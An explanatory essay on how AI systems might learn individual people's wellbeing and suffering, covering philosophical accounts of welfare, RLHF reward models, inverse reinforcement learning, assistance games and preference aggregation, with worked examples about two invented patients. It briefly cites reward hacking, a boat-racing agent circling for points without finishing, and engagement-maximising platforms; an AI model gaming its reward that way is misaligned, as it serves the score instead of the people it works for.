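# Learning what suffering and wellbeing mean to individual people, and why they are hard to quantify

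## What does it mean to learn a person's own idea of suffering and wellbeing?

Some AI systems, such as assistants that plan a user's week, health coaches and companion chatbots, are meant to act for one person's good. Such a system has to estimate from data what harms its user and what makes the user's life go well, because no developer can write down the right answer for every user in advance. Wellbeing means how well a life, or a stretch of a life, goes for the person living it. Suffering is experience that is bad for the person who has it, and welfare is the two taken together. Philosophers have disagreed about wellbeing since Plato, and economists and psychologists have tried many ways of measuring it. Developers who train AI systems on human judgements face both the disagreement and the difficulty of measurement.

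Suppose Joan and Peter have the same chronic lower back pain and describe it in the same words. The drug that dulls the pain also slows their thinking. Joan is retired, sleeps badly and wants relief above everything else. Peter translates contracts, likes the work, and would rather be in pain than struggle to follow a sentence. Each has an AI assistant that tracks doses and drafts questions for the doctor. A good assistant would help Joan ask for better pain control and help Peter ask for the lowest dose that makes his pain bearable. But the assistant has no access to what either of them feels, only to what they type, what they choose and perhaps some readings from a watch.

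Value learning means inferring a system's goal from human data instead of writing it by hand. The usual reason for doing this, given in *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020), is that human values are too complex to program, and philosophers cannot even agree on how to paraphrase a word like "happiness". But a system that judges its progress by a goal seems unable to learn that same goal. Petersen reports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's answer, that the goal stays fixed while the system's estimate of its content changes. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to realise whatever values he has described in an envelope. Similarly, Peter's assistant would have the fixed goal of doing what is good for Peter, and would use his messages and habits as clues to what that is.

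There is a fact about what an envelope contains, but it is less obvious what the corresponding fact about Peter is. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) complained that existing proposals for value learning did not satisfactorily define the values a system should learn.

### Three accounts of wellbeing

The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) defines wellbeing as what is good for someone in itself, unlike things such as wealth, which are good only for what they lead to. Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three families, following Derek Parfit's 1984 classification. Parfit's classification remains the standard one, though *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a broader one.

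On the hedonist account, wellbeing is the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. Jeremy Bentham valued each experience by its intensity and duration, so a system built on his view would have to learn how good or bad Joan feels through the day, and for how long. This seems close to Joan's own idea of wellbeing. But on this account, Peter's clear head would matter only so far as it made his hours more pleasant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes a soul choosing between eighty years of fulfilling human life and the life of an oyster, which feels faint pleasure and can live as long as one likes. If Bentham were right, a long enough oyster life would be better, but many people say they would never choose it. Robert Nozick's experience machine gives its user pleasant delusions, and an assistant that aimed only at pleasant feeling could do the same to Peter.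 It would have no reason to prefer that he do good work rather than falsely believe he does.

Desire accounts identify wellbeing with getting what one wants. They suit Peter well, since they treat his wish to keep a clear head as important in its own right. But the system now has to learn which of his wants count. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) describes two disputes about this. Some theorists count only desires about the overall shape of one's life and leave out passing wishes. Some count only the desires a person would have after clear and informed reflection, whatever the person's behaviour shows. All these accounts make the individual the judge of what is good for him, but they have difficulty explaining how something can be good for a person who never wanted it. If Joan takes up choir singing on a neighbour's whim and it turns out to be the best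 part of her month, no earlier desire of hers explains why it was good for her.

Objective list accounts hold that certain things, such as knowledge and deep relationships, are good for people regardless of how they feel about them. A system built on such a list would need to learn a lot about Joan's circumstances, such as whether she sees her friends and can get around, but little about her attitudes. The obvious worries are who writes the list and whether anyone may act on it against her wishes.

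On all three accounts, it is good for Joan to be rid of pain she hates, and many ordinary cases are like hers. The accounts disagree when a person's feelings, wants and circumstances conflict, as Peter's do, and in those cases a system needs to know about the particular person. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI for human flourishing, goes further, holding that what makes up a good life may itself differ with culture, individual development and situation. It warns against treating wellbeing as a single objective to maximise.

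### Why suffering is more than wellbeing with a minus sign

A system that has learned what is good for Joan may not have learned what is bad for her, because suffering may not simply be the lower half of one scale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have mostly discussed what is good for people, and have turned more recently to what is bad for them.

Suffering is an experience, whereas wellbeing can also be a judgment of a whole life, and a life can go well overall despite a terrible year. A single net score doesn't show this difference. A score of zero could describe a dull, painless week or a week of both agony and joy.

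Pain adds a further difficulty, because people can be in pain without suffering. Two women in labour may feel equally strong pain, yet one asks for an epidural while the other refuses it because she wants to feel the birth. A runner whose legs burn on the last hill may hate the burning, put up with it for the sake of the race, or enjoy it. If she only puts up with it, the pain is still bad, though perhaps worth it. But some people enjoy pain. In *Subjectivists Should Say*, the philosopher Jennifer Hawkins builds on work by Gwen Bradford to argue that people who love very hot food or a deep massage often enjoy the hurting itself. She concludes that pain is bad by default because of how it feels, but stops being bad when the person likes or values it.

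Bradford's argument about the massage counts against calculating the value of an experience as enjoyment minus pain. If an hour's massage hurts more and more while the client's enjoyment stays level, this calculation implies that the massage is getting steadily worse for her, but it doesn't seem to be. Her enjoyment cancels the badness of the pain, so the pain shouldn't be subtracted.

By contrast, Hawkins also points out that a newborn's pain is bad for it even though the newborn probably has no attitudes that evaluate the pain. People with pain asymbolia, a rare neurological condition, can say exactly where a needle is pricking them and whether it feels sharp or burning, and they may smile as they say it. Hawkins thinks that what they feel is neither unpleasant nor bad. A system that equated the word "burning" with suffering would therefore misjudge people with asymbolia, and it would also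 miss the newborn's pain if it waited for a complaint. Some philosophers disagree with Hawkins and insist that extreme, lasting pain would be bad even for someone who somehow welcomed it. Hawkins grants that it is hard to imagine any actual person welcoming such pain.

The choice matters for measurement too. Gabriel and colleagues describe the U-index, which measures how much time a person spends in an unpleasant state. Its rationale is that most practical measures aim to reduce suffering rather than to maximise happiness. Critics reply that relief from suffering is not enough for a life to go well. Peter, on his small dose, may well score worse on the U-index than Joan on her large one, even though he would say he had chosen correctly.

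### Subjective, but not infallible

People often call welfare subjective, but the word covers several ideas. Hawkins defines a purely subjective theory as one on which things are good or bad for a person only because of that person's attitudes. In a purely objective theory, attitudes play no such role, and hybrid theories lie in between. Her view of pain requires a hybrid theory, which she regards as very nearly subjectivist. She thinks subjectivists most want to protect the idea that nothing can be good for a person who is against it, which she qualifies with "at the right time" and "in the right way".

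The hedges leave plenty of room for error. A clear head may be good for Peter because he cares about his work, but he can still be wrong about which dose will give him one. He can also fail to act on what he cares about. Sotala cites an experiment in which children point at one of two trays of treats, knowing they will get the treats from the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and so get only two. This doesn't show that they prefer fewer treats. Sotala also draws on Kent Berridge's research showing that wanting and liking depend on distinct brain processes, so an intervention can suppress one without affecting the other. A person may therefore crave something and get little enjoyment from it.

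So an assistant can hold that Joan's attitudes determine her welfare and still treat her statements and choices as fallible evidence of those attitudes. The method used to measure welfare also doesn't settle what welfare is. Gabriel and colleagues call life-satisfaction questionnaires the subjective approach, but someone who believes in an objective list can use them, and a subjectivist can distrust them.

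### Six things a system could aim at

Someone with a settled view of wellbeing would still have to choose what the assistant should follow. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six options: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values.

Suppose Peter tells an assistant that he wants his pain gone tonight. An assistant that followed instructions literally would suggest the largest dose his prescription allows, even if that left him too drowsy to finish a contract due at nine. Following his intention would be better, since he meant to sleep and then work. But intentions can rest on bad information, and people sometimes intend things that will hurt them.

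Revealed preferences are those that a person's behaviour shows. They are attractive because the data exist and welfare economists have studied them at length. Gabriel doubts that they have much authority. People choose what harms them through ignorance, through addiction, or because they give too little weight to the future. They also have preferences about how other people should live. And people who have had little may learn not to want more, a point he takes from the economist Amartya Sen. Informed preferences, the ones Peter would have if he were rational and knew the facts, would remove his mistakes about side effects. But nobody can observe them, so the designer has to correct the preferences that people do show and defend the correction. Even with perfect information, a person might still want to harm themselves.

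A person's interests are what is objectively best for them. Gabriel thinks people disagree less about these than one might suppose, since most accept core elements such as health, shelter and social relationships. Interests are a limited target when several people are involved, because stealing may be in my interest even though I am not entitled to steal. Gabriel therefore turns to values, where the system does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it, and then to principles that combine several of the targets.

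For the narrower task of learning one person's welfare, preferences and interests matter most. Desire accounts of welfare correspond to preferences, revealed or informed, while objective lists correspond to interests. A hedonist would have to count pleasure under interests too, because it isn't a separate option among Gabriel's six. More data will not settle whether to use preferences or interests. Gabriel argues that studying what people do and believe cannot by itself settle what a system ought to do, because people could be mistaken and because someone has already decided whose behaviour to study.

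### From an experience to an action

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts its behaviour to receive more. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is used when nobody can write a formula for the reward. People compare pairs of outputs and mark the better one. Developers use these judgements to train a reward model, a function that scores each output or outcome, so that the outputs people preferred tend to score higher. They then train the main system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

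The score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that training optimises in place of the thing that matters. Some proxy is unavoidable. Gabriel and colleagues point out that no instrument measures pleasure, so researchers measure things they expect to accompany it, and that the easiest things to measure are often the worst guides. Income, for example, is easy to record but often doesn't lead to satisfaction with life.

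Between Peter's sore back and anything his assistant does there are five links, and a different kind of error enters at each.

1. From experience to report or choice, the error is misreporting or mischoosing. Peter may forget how bad the morning was, or take a pill he did not really want. People also differ in scale use, the way each of them turns a feeling into a number, so that the same pain may be Joan's eight and Peter's five.
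2. From report or choice to data, the error is omission. The assistant's log holds the dose and leaves out the reason. Behaviour also reveals preferences only about situations that people actually meet, which, as Gabriel notes, makes emergencies hard to model.
3. From data to reward model, the error is picking the wrong explanation. Many different reward functions fit the same behaviour. If Peter skips his evening dose, he may want a clear head, or fear dependence, or have forgotten.
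4. From reward model to objective, the error is misspecification. Somebody has to decide what total the system should raise, and over what period. Gabriel and colleagues observe that recommender systems tend to optimise for short-term reward, which may or may not serve the user's longer-term goals.
5. From objective to action, there are errors of cause and of exploitation. Joan's good days may be the days she gardens, and sending her out to dig on a bad day could still make her worse. A system may also find a way to a high score that nobody had in mind. Gabriel's example is an agent in a boat-racing game which circled endlessly, collecting points, and never finished the race.

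Improving a later link does not fix errors in an earlier one. If Joan understates her pain out of politeness, a more accurate reward model will reproduce the understatement more accurately, unless the assistant has other evidence about her pain.

### Knowing what matters and giving it a number

Understanding a person's suffering and wellbeing involves two problems, learning what matters to them and measuring how much. A friend of Peter's may understand that his work comes first without being able to put a number on how much it matters to him. A nurse may know that his pain is six out of ten but not what it keeps him from doing.

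Data can also be ordinal or cardinal. Ordinal data give only an order, such as that Peter prefers the light dose to the strong one. Cardinal data also give the size of the differences. A preference comparison is ordinal because the person says only which of two options is better, not how much better, although developers can sometimes infer more from many such comparisons by adding assumptions. A rating out of ten is cardinal only if the steps between the numbers are equal, and comparing Joan's rating with Peter's requires a further assumption about their scales.

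Knowing only how a person ranks the options may not be enough, as a small calculation shows. Petersen describes a design of Bostrom's in which the system gives a probability to each of many possible accounts of what is valuable and acts on the weighted average. Suppose an assistant thinks a new user is 60 per cent likely to be like Joan and 40 per cent likely to be like Peter. In this invented example, the strong dose is worth 10 and the light dose 4 to someone like Joan, while the strong dose is worth 2 and the light dose 9 to someone like Peter. The strong dose then averages 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 and the light dose averages 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.0, so the assistant favours the strong one.

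Now suppose that a fogged day is far worse for a Peter than that, and the strong dose is worth −10 to him. He still prefers the light dose, so a record of which dose such people choose would look the same. But the average for the strong dose falls to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2, and the assistant should now favour the light one.

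## What do people's choices reveal about their welfare?

If Peter's assistant knows only which dose he prefers, it cannot tell whether he mildly dislikes fogged days or dreads them. A record of how often he takes each dose can reveal more, provided the assistant makes an assumption about how he chooses. Computer scientists call the general method inverse reinforcement learning because it reverses the usual order, inferring the reward from observed behaviour.

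### From behaviour back to a reward

The assistant records the situations Peter was in and what he did in each. Its designers supply a model of how a person with given wants would act. The assistant uses this model to calculate how probable Peter's actions would be under each of many candidate reward functions, which are hypotheses about what he wants. It then picks the candidate that makes his actions most probable. Bayesian versions instead assign a probability to each candidate, based on both the record and how plausible the candidate was beforehand.

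The simplest model assumes that people always do what is best by their own lights. But then a single evening on which Peter picked up the wrong packet would count as proof that he wanted what was in it. A common alternative lets people make mistakes, and makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones:

P(a) ∝ exp(β U(a))

Here U(a) is the value of action a to the person, P(a) is the probability that the person takes it, and β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. People choose at random when β = 0 and almost always choose the best option when β is large. If the light dose is worth one unit more to Peter than the strong one, he takes the light dose half the time at β = 0, about 73 per cent of the time at β = 1 and over 99 per cent of the time at β = 5.

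The same calculation can be run in reverse, from Peter's choices to his preferences. If he takes the light dose on eight evenings out of ten, the odds are four to one, so β times the difference in value must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. If β is 1, the light dose is better by 1.39 units. If Peter is more careless and β is 0.5, it is better by 2.77. The frequency of his lapses is therefore evidence of how strong his preference is, which a ranking alone would not provide, but the estimate depends on the assumed β. The same choices also fit a β of −1 and a difference of −1.39, in which case the strong dose is better for Peter and he tends to choose what is worse for him.

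An assistant that just copied what Peter does would also copy his mistakes, such as forgetting his pill on some evenings. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* notes that, in general, imitation can at best match human performance. Ambitious value learning instead seeks a function that captures what people care about, so that a more capable system could make things go better for them than they could themselves.

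### When the person knows that the machine is learning

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two problems with having a machine learn a person's reward by watching them and then act on it. The machine may adopt the reward as its own, so that after watching someone make coffee every morning, it tries to get coffee for itself instead of for the person. Giving the machine the permanent goal of serving the person's reward easily fixes this. Watching is also a poor way to learn, because someone making coffee efficiently won't stop to show where the spare beans are.

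They therefore describe the problem as a game for two players, now usually called an assistance game. The person knows a parameter θ (theta), which determines what is worth having, while the machine starts with only a probability for each possible θ. Both players see the state of the world and each other's actions. They receive the same reward, which depends on the state, their actions and θ. Because the reward is shared, the machine has a reason to learn θ and the person has a reason to teach it.

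In their example, a person can make two items, choosing between paperclips and staples, and then a machine can make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.52, the person slightly prefers paperclips and, working alone, would make two of them, worth 1.04, because one of each is worth only 1.00. But a machine that starts with no idea of θ and sees two paperclips will estimate θ at about 0.75 and make 90 more, worth 46.8. If the person made one of each instead, the machine would make 50 of each, worth 50. The person therefore does better by giving up 0.04 to avoid misleading the machine.

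People who know that a machine is learning from them have reason to choose differently, and a system that ignores this will misinterpret their choices. Peter might take the light dose on a day when he hardly needs a clear head, because he wants the assistant to remember that he prefers that dose. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the machine's conclusion from an action depends on the person's whole strategy, including what they would have done with a different goal. The assistant cannot observe that strategy directly, so it again has to assume a model of the person.

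The 2026 paper also keeps the original assumption that the person knows the objective. This is reasonable for paperclips but much less so for welfare, since Peter can be wrong about which dose leaves him clear-headed, and he may find out what he cares about only as he goes along.

### Why even the sign is undetermined

The negative β in Peter's case is a small example of a general result. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits the explanation of behaviour into two parts, a reward R and a planner p. The reward represents what the person wants. The planner turns those wants into actions and contains all of the person's rationality, biases and bad habits. A pair (p, R) fits the person if the planner, given that reward, produces exactly what the person does.

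Even if an observer knew exactly what a person would do in every situation, which no real observer does, any reward would still fit the person's behaviour. Any reward can be paired with a planner that ignores it and outputs the observed behaviour. The usual response is that such an explanation is absurdly contrived. Scientists face endless explanations for any set of data and prefer the simple ones, so perhaps a preference for simplicity would also pick out the right pair of reward and planner.

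Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that it does not. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and three silly explanations turn out to be about as short as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing, and the behaviour just happens.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do, in each situation, for its own sake.
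- The person hates doing exactly what they do and always picks the worst available action.

Each of these needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself, which every explanation has to contain anyway. They also show that any sensible pair of planner and reward has an opposite with a description of nearly the same length. Suppose we replace a rational planner with one that minimises whatever reward it receives, and replace its reward R with −R. The two reversals cancel, so a rational person who wants R and a perfectly irrational person who wants −R act identically in every situation.

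The results hold only for programming languages that can briefly express operations like "put a minus sign in front", as ordinary languages can. It is less certain that the explanation most of us would accept is longer than the silly ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but state it as a conjecture, and the mirror-image result does not depend on it. A sensible account of a person has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A description of what people do does not include the strength of each bias, because someone has to decide which part of the behaviour is the bias.

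Suppose Joan opens a news app forty times a day and tells her assistant most evenings that she regrets it. She may like the app, choose well, and not mean her complaints seriously, in which case the assistant should put the app on her home screen. She may want long quiet mornings but open the app out of habit, in which case the assistant should hide it. Or everything she chooses may be bad for her, in which case the assistant should obstruct all her choices. All three explanations can predict forty openings and a complaint tomorrow, and another year of records would not show which is right.

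Everyone assumes Joan isn't perfectly irrational, but her record doesn't rule it out. A more realistic worry is about the app alone. Sensible people could disagree about whether she likes it or is stuck with it, and so about whether opening it once more makes her day better or worse. Many other ambiguities are harmless by comparison. For example, multiplying all of Joan's rewards by ten, or adding five to each, would not change what she should do. An assistant that overestimates how much she likes the app may waste some of her time, but one that is wrong about whether the app helps or harms her will do more harm the more effectively it acts on that belief.

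Armstrong and Mindermann also give a case where both explanations are plausible. Alice is playing poker against Bob, holds a very strong hand, and calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confident play that he holds the one hand that beats hers. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, yet the call fits both. Examining Alice's thoughts could show which explanation is right if they came with reliable labels such as "estimate from cards". Armstrong and Mindermann concede that watching her play other hands would also help in practice, but only because we already assume a great deal about how people work.

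### What can be added to the record

People constantly guess what others want, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that they do not come from observation alone. A machine would need some too, and could get them in several ways.

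Designers could build an assumption about rationality into the model. Requiring β to be positive is enough to rule out the possibility that a person tends to choose what she likes least, and few people would object. But the noisy-choice model treats mistakes as random, and Joan's may not be. If she opens the app out of habit forty times a day, the model will count this as forty pieces of evidence that she likes it. In 2015, Owain Evans and colleagues tried to correct for this by estimating a person's preferences together with particular biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead or giving too much weight to the immediate future. This helps when the person's actual bias is one the designer has included.

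A machine could also try to learn the biases from data. Armstrong and Mindermann describe one early method as promising. It starts from a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit someone who errs systematically. Another approach learns the planner from examples in which the right answer is known. If Joan is trying to reach a shop before it closes, for instance, anyone can see which of her turns were mistakes. But the first approach relies on the assumption that people are not far from rational, and the second on the assumption that Joan errs about her own good in the way she errs about streets. The second assumption is doubtful, because people can repeat a choice they regret many times, which they don't do with a wrong turn.

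Joan could be mistaken even when she tells us that she regrets the app. In the discussion beneath *What is ambitious value learning?*, one commenter proposes first learning how people want their lives to go, then using that to decide which of their behaviour to learn from. The essay's author replies that this assumes people may be mistaken in anything they do, but not in what they say about how they want to live. The author considers this better than most such assumptions, but thinks it could still be wrong. The commenter agrees, and admits to almost certainly being mistaken about how they want their own life to go. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experimental evidence that people's judgements of their own values shift with the order of the questions. Joan may also say she regrets the app because she thinks a sensible woman of her age ought to regret it.

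Joan's regret is still useful, even though it can be mistaken. Habit distorts what she does at ten in the morning more than what she says at nine in the evening, and embarrassment probably has a greater effect on what she says. Because the two records have different weaknesses, a disagreement between them gives an assistant grounds to doubt both and find out more. If it had only the openings, it would have no reason to suspect a problem.

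### How often people choose what they expect to make them happy

How much this matters depends on how often people's choices differ from what would be best for their welfare. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues presented hypothetical choices to 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a representative telephone sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 Cornell University students. One choice was between a job paying $80,000 that allows seven and a half hours of sleep and a job paying $140,000 with unusual hours and six hours of sleep. Most respondents said both which option they would choose and which they thought would make them happier, or more satisfied with life. The others answered only one of these questions, so that the researchers could check whether answering both made people's answers artificially consistent.

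On average, what people said they would choose matched what they expected would make them happier 83 per cent of the time. Expected happiness was by far the best single predictor of choice. If people's predictions about their own happiness are reliable, these results support the assumption that people usually choose in their own interest.

The disagreements tended to run in one direction, however. In the Denver sample, 12 per cent thought the job with more sleep would make them happier but would take the better-paid one, and only 1 per cent did the reverse. Among students the figures were 23 and 1 per cent. In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, such as a shorter commute or living near friends, more people chose the option with more money than predicted it would make them happier. The researchers also included a choice between an apple and an orange as a check on their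 method. Only 5 per cent of students chose the fruit they thought would make them less happy, with no tendency in either direction.

The gap between choice and expected happiness was widest for a decision that matters a good deal to students, whether to follow their passion or take a more practical career path. Thirty-five per cent expected to be happier following their passion but would choose the practical path. (The student percentages exclude those who expected no difference in happiness.) Choice and expected happiness therefore agreed least in some of the cases where an assistant might most want to rely on that agreement.

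These students may be making a mistake. Christopher Hsee and colleagues have argued that people who are choosing give too little weight to how they will feel and too much to things they can count, such as pay. Benjamin and colleagues suggest instead that the students want other things as well as their own happiness. They found that sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status all helped to predict choices even after accounting for expected happiness. A hedonist would say the students are choosing badly, and a desire theorist might say they are choosing well. The survey can't show which of them is right, because the same answers could come from students who want only happiness and plan badly for it, or from students who plan well for several goals.

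The study is also limited, as its authors acknowledge, because it relied on hypothetical choices and predictions of happiness. It therefore shows what people expect rather than what happens to them.

### What happened when people left Facebook

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues ran a randomised experiment in which people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election. Compared with people who kept their accounts, they spent less time online and more time watching television alone and socialising with family and friends. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and reported higher wellbeing.

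Economists can estimate how much people benefit from a free service by asking how much money they would demand to go without it. Allcott and colleagues suggest that this method may overstate what consumers gain from Facebook. In their experiment, people reported better lives without Facebook, and afterward they valued it less and continued to use it less.

Part of the explanation is probably that users had misjudged how they would feel without Facebook, since people who had tried a month away priced it lower. But the month may also have weakened a habit or changed what they wanted, in which case neither price was a mistake when they gave it. People who left Facebook also knew less about the news. Someone who wants to be well informed, even if it lowers their mood, could reasonably demand payment to leave and still report a more pleasant month. The result is also an average over many people,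 so it gives Joan's assistant a reason to suspect that she might be better off with less of her news app, but it doesn't show that she would be.

### How more use can mean less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how such a gap could arise even on a platform that aims only to benefit its users. They compare the platform to a kind party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest absent-mindedly empties it, though the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

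In their model, an impulsive self and a reflective self share control of the user. After each item on the platform, there is a probability p that the item has hooked the impulsive self, and the user then goes on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item while still interested, and has a probability q of remaining interested after each one. Time spent on an item could have gone to something else worth W. Averaging over sessions gives:

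benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The left-hand term in each line covers the part of the session that the user wants. The right-hand term covers the part when the reflective self wants to stop but the impulsive self keeps scrolling. The reflective self does not open the app if the benefit would be negative.

Some invented numbers show what follows. Let each item be worth 2 and the alternative use of the time be worth 1.

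| Content | q | p | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Harder still | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| At the limit | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Users in the bottom two rows view ten items per session, but one group gains nothing and the other gains ten units, so a platform that measures only session length cannot tell them apart. If the platform keeps raising p because sessions keep getting longer, use climbs until the user gains nothing, and a slightly higher p makes the user quit. The platform would see its most engaged users suddenly delete their accounts for no apparent reason. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when p is the only thing the platform can change, the longest sessions always leave the user with zero benefit.

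But the material that keeps people on a platform is often also the material they enjoy. Suppose that an item's value rises from 2 towards 2.8 as p rises from 0 towards 1. The benefit then grows from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls to nothing when p is about 0.9. At first, as p rises, longer sessions mean happier users. It is hard to find out where that stops, and Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms collect some evidence besides behaviour within a session.

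The model depends on a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say is unavoidable. Kleinberg and colleagues count the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones and treat the impulsive self as an obstacle. That seems right for crisps, but less clear for someone whose reflective self is joyless and whose impulses are mostly to spend time with friends. The model also assumes the reflective self decides whether to open the app. It therefore fits a person who opens an app once and loses the evening better than it fits Joan, because it would count each of her forty openings as a considered decision in the app's favour.

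## What is lost when people only say which answer they prefer?

Developers who train chatbots mostly collect preference comparisons. These choices are more deliberate than opening an app, so habit influences them less, but they only rank the answers and don't show how much better one is than another. An answer that would waste a day of Peter's work is marked as worse in the same way as an answer with a clumsy sentence.

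### Turning comparisons into scores

To train a reward model on these comparisons, developers need a formula that connects them with scores. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer a has score r(a) and answer b has score r(b), the probability that a person prefers a is:

P(a beats b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

This is the noisy-choice model from Peter's doses, with two options and β = 1. An answer that leads by 3 wins about 95 per cent of comparisons.

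Developers then look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Adding logarithms is easier than multiplying thousands of probabilities, so they adjust the reward model to minimise:

loss = −Σ ln P(winner beats loser)

The sum covers every comparison in the data. Each training step raises the scores of preferred answers and lowers those of rejected ones, and the adjustment is largest where the model had the order badly wrong.

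With only two answers, the best fit needs no computer. If a wins a share p of its comparisons with b, the loss is smallest when the predicted probability equals p, which gives:

r(a) − r(b) = ln(p / (1 − p))

One answer's lead over another is the logarithm of its odds of winning, as it was for Peter's doses. Only differences between scores have meaning, so no score marks the point where an answer stops helping and starts doing harm.

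If one person had made all the comparisons, and her mistakes followed the formula, the winning answer's lead in score would measure how much more she valued it. But developers usually pool comparisons from many people and fit the scores as if one error-prone person had made them all. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls this person a "mythical user".

### Why a mild majority can outweigh a severe loss

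*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but does not reach the reward model. Examples include a person's income and instructions that a developer gave to only one group of raters. In the paper's illustration, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. Most students get slightly better answers, but poorer students miss information they need to see how they could afford college.

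Suppose a new answer leaves nine users 1 unit better off than a neutral answer would, and a tenth user 50 units worse off. If all ten mark the answer that is better for them, the new answer wins 90 per cent of comparisons and its fitted score is higher by ln 9, about 2.2. Training would therefore make the chatbot give this answer more often, even though it lowers mean welfare by 4.1 units, because (9 × 1 − 50)/10 = −4.1. The comparisons would be the same if the tenth user were 5,000 units worse off.

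Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with more than two answers, the fitted scores rank the answers by a voting rule called Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a random person chooses it over a random alternative. This ranking does not always match the ranking by average welfare. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

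*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), by Halpern, Micha and colleagues, reviews research that treats alignment as a problem of combining people's preferences. It includes a short proof that the best-fitting scores rank answers by Borda count, which is an answer's observed win rate averaged over its rivals. At the best fit, changing a single answer's score cannot reduce the loss, so each answer's average predicted win rate must equal its Borda count. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the answer with the higher Borda count must also have the higher score.

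Very large gains and losses have little effect on the count. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that each person contributes only an answer's percentile in their own ranking. An answer that loses someone a college place therefore counts the same as one that wastes their afternoon, if each comes last in the ranking. They also warn that a system that gave extreme preferences their full weight might cater to a small group that holds them.

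Borda count can also favour an answer that nobody likes much. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of reader. The first values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values the short summary at 4, the medium one at 1 and the long one at 0. The third values the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. If everyone always chooses the summary they value more, the medium one beats each of the others for two types out of three, so it has the highest Borda count, even though its average value is 1 and the others average 1.33. With Bradley–Terry noise, its lead shrinks to a fraction of a per cent, but it still comes first. The same ranking rule applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate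 reward model.

The result also depends on which answers the developers include. Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, estimated how much respondents valued each option, and varied how often each option would appear in comparisons while keeping respondents' preferences the same. This could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136.

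Fitted scores sometimes rank answers by average welfare. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this happens when people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same random pattern for every answer, and the pattern's shape meets a mild condition. These conditions may roughly hold when people differ only in small, unsystematic ways. They don't hold in the Pell Grant example, where information about the grant mildly annoys most customers but is vital to a few.

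### Can noise show how much people care?

Peter's lapses with his pills were evidence of how strongly he preferred the light dose. Gölz and colleagues point out that many noisy comparisons of the same pairs by one person would also be evidence of how strong that person's preferences are. But when developers pool comparisons from different people, they can't distinguish a person who barely cares from two people who care a great deal and disagree.

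Suppose the ten users now sometimes pick the answer that is worse for them, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Each of the nine who gain 1 unit picks the new answer 73 per cent of the time, and the tenth almost never does, so the new answer wins about 66 per cent of comparisons overall. Now imagine ten other users who each gain 0.65 units and so pick the new answer about 66 per cent of the time. The two groups would produce the same win rate however many anonymous comparisons the developers collected, but the new answer lowers average welfare by 4.1 units in the first group and raises it by 0.65 in the second.

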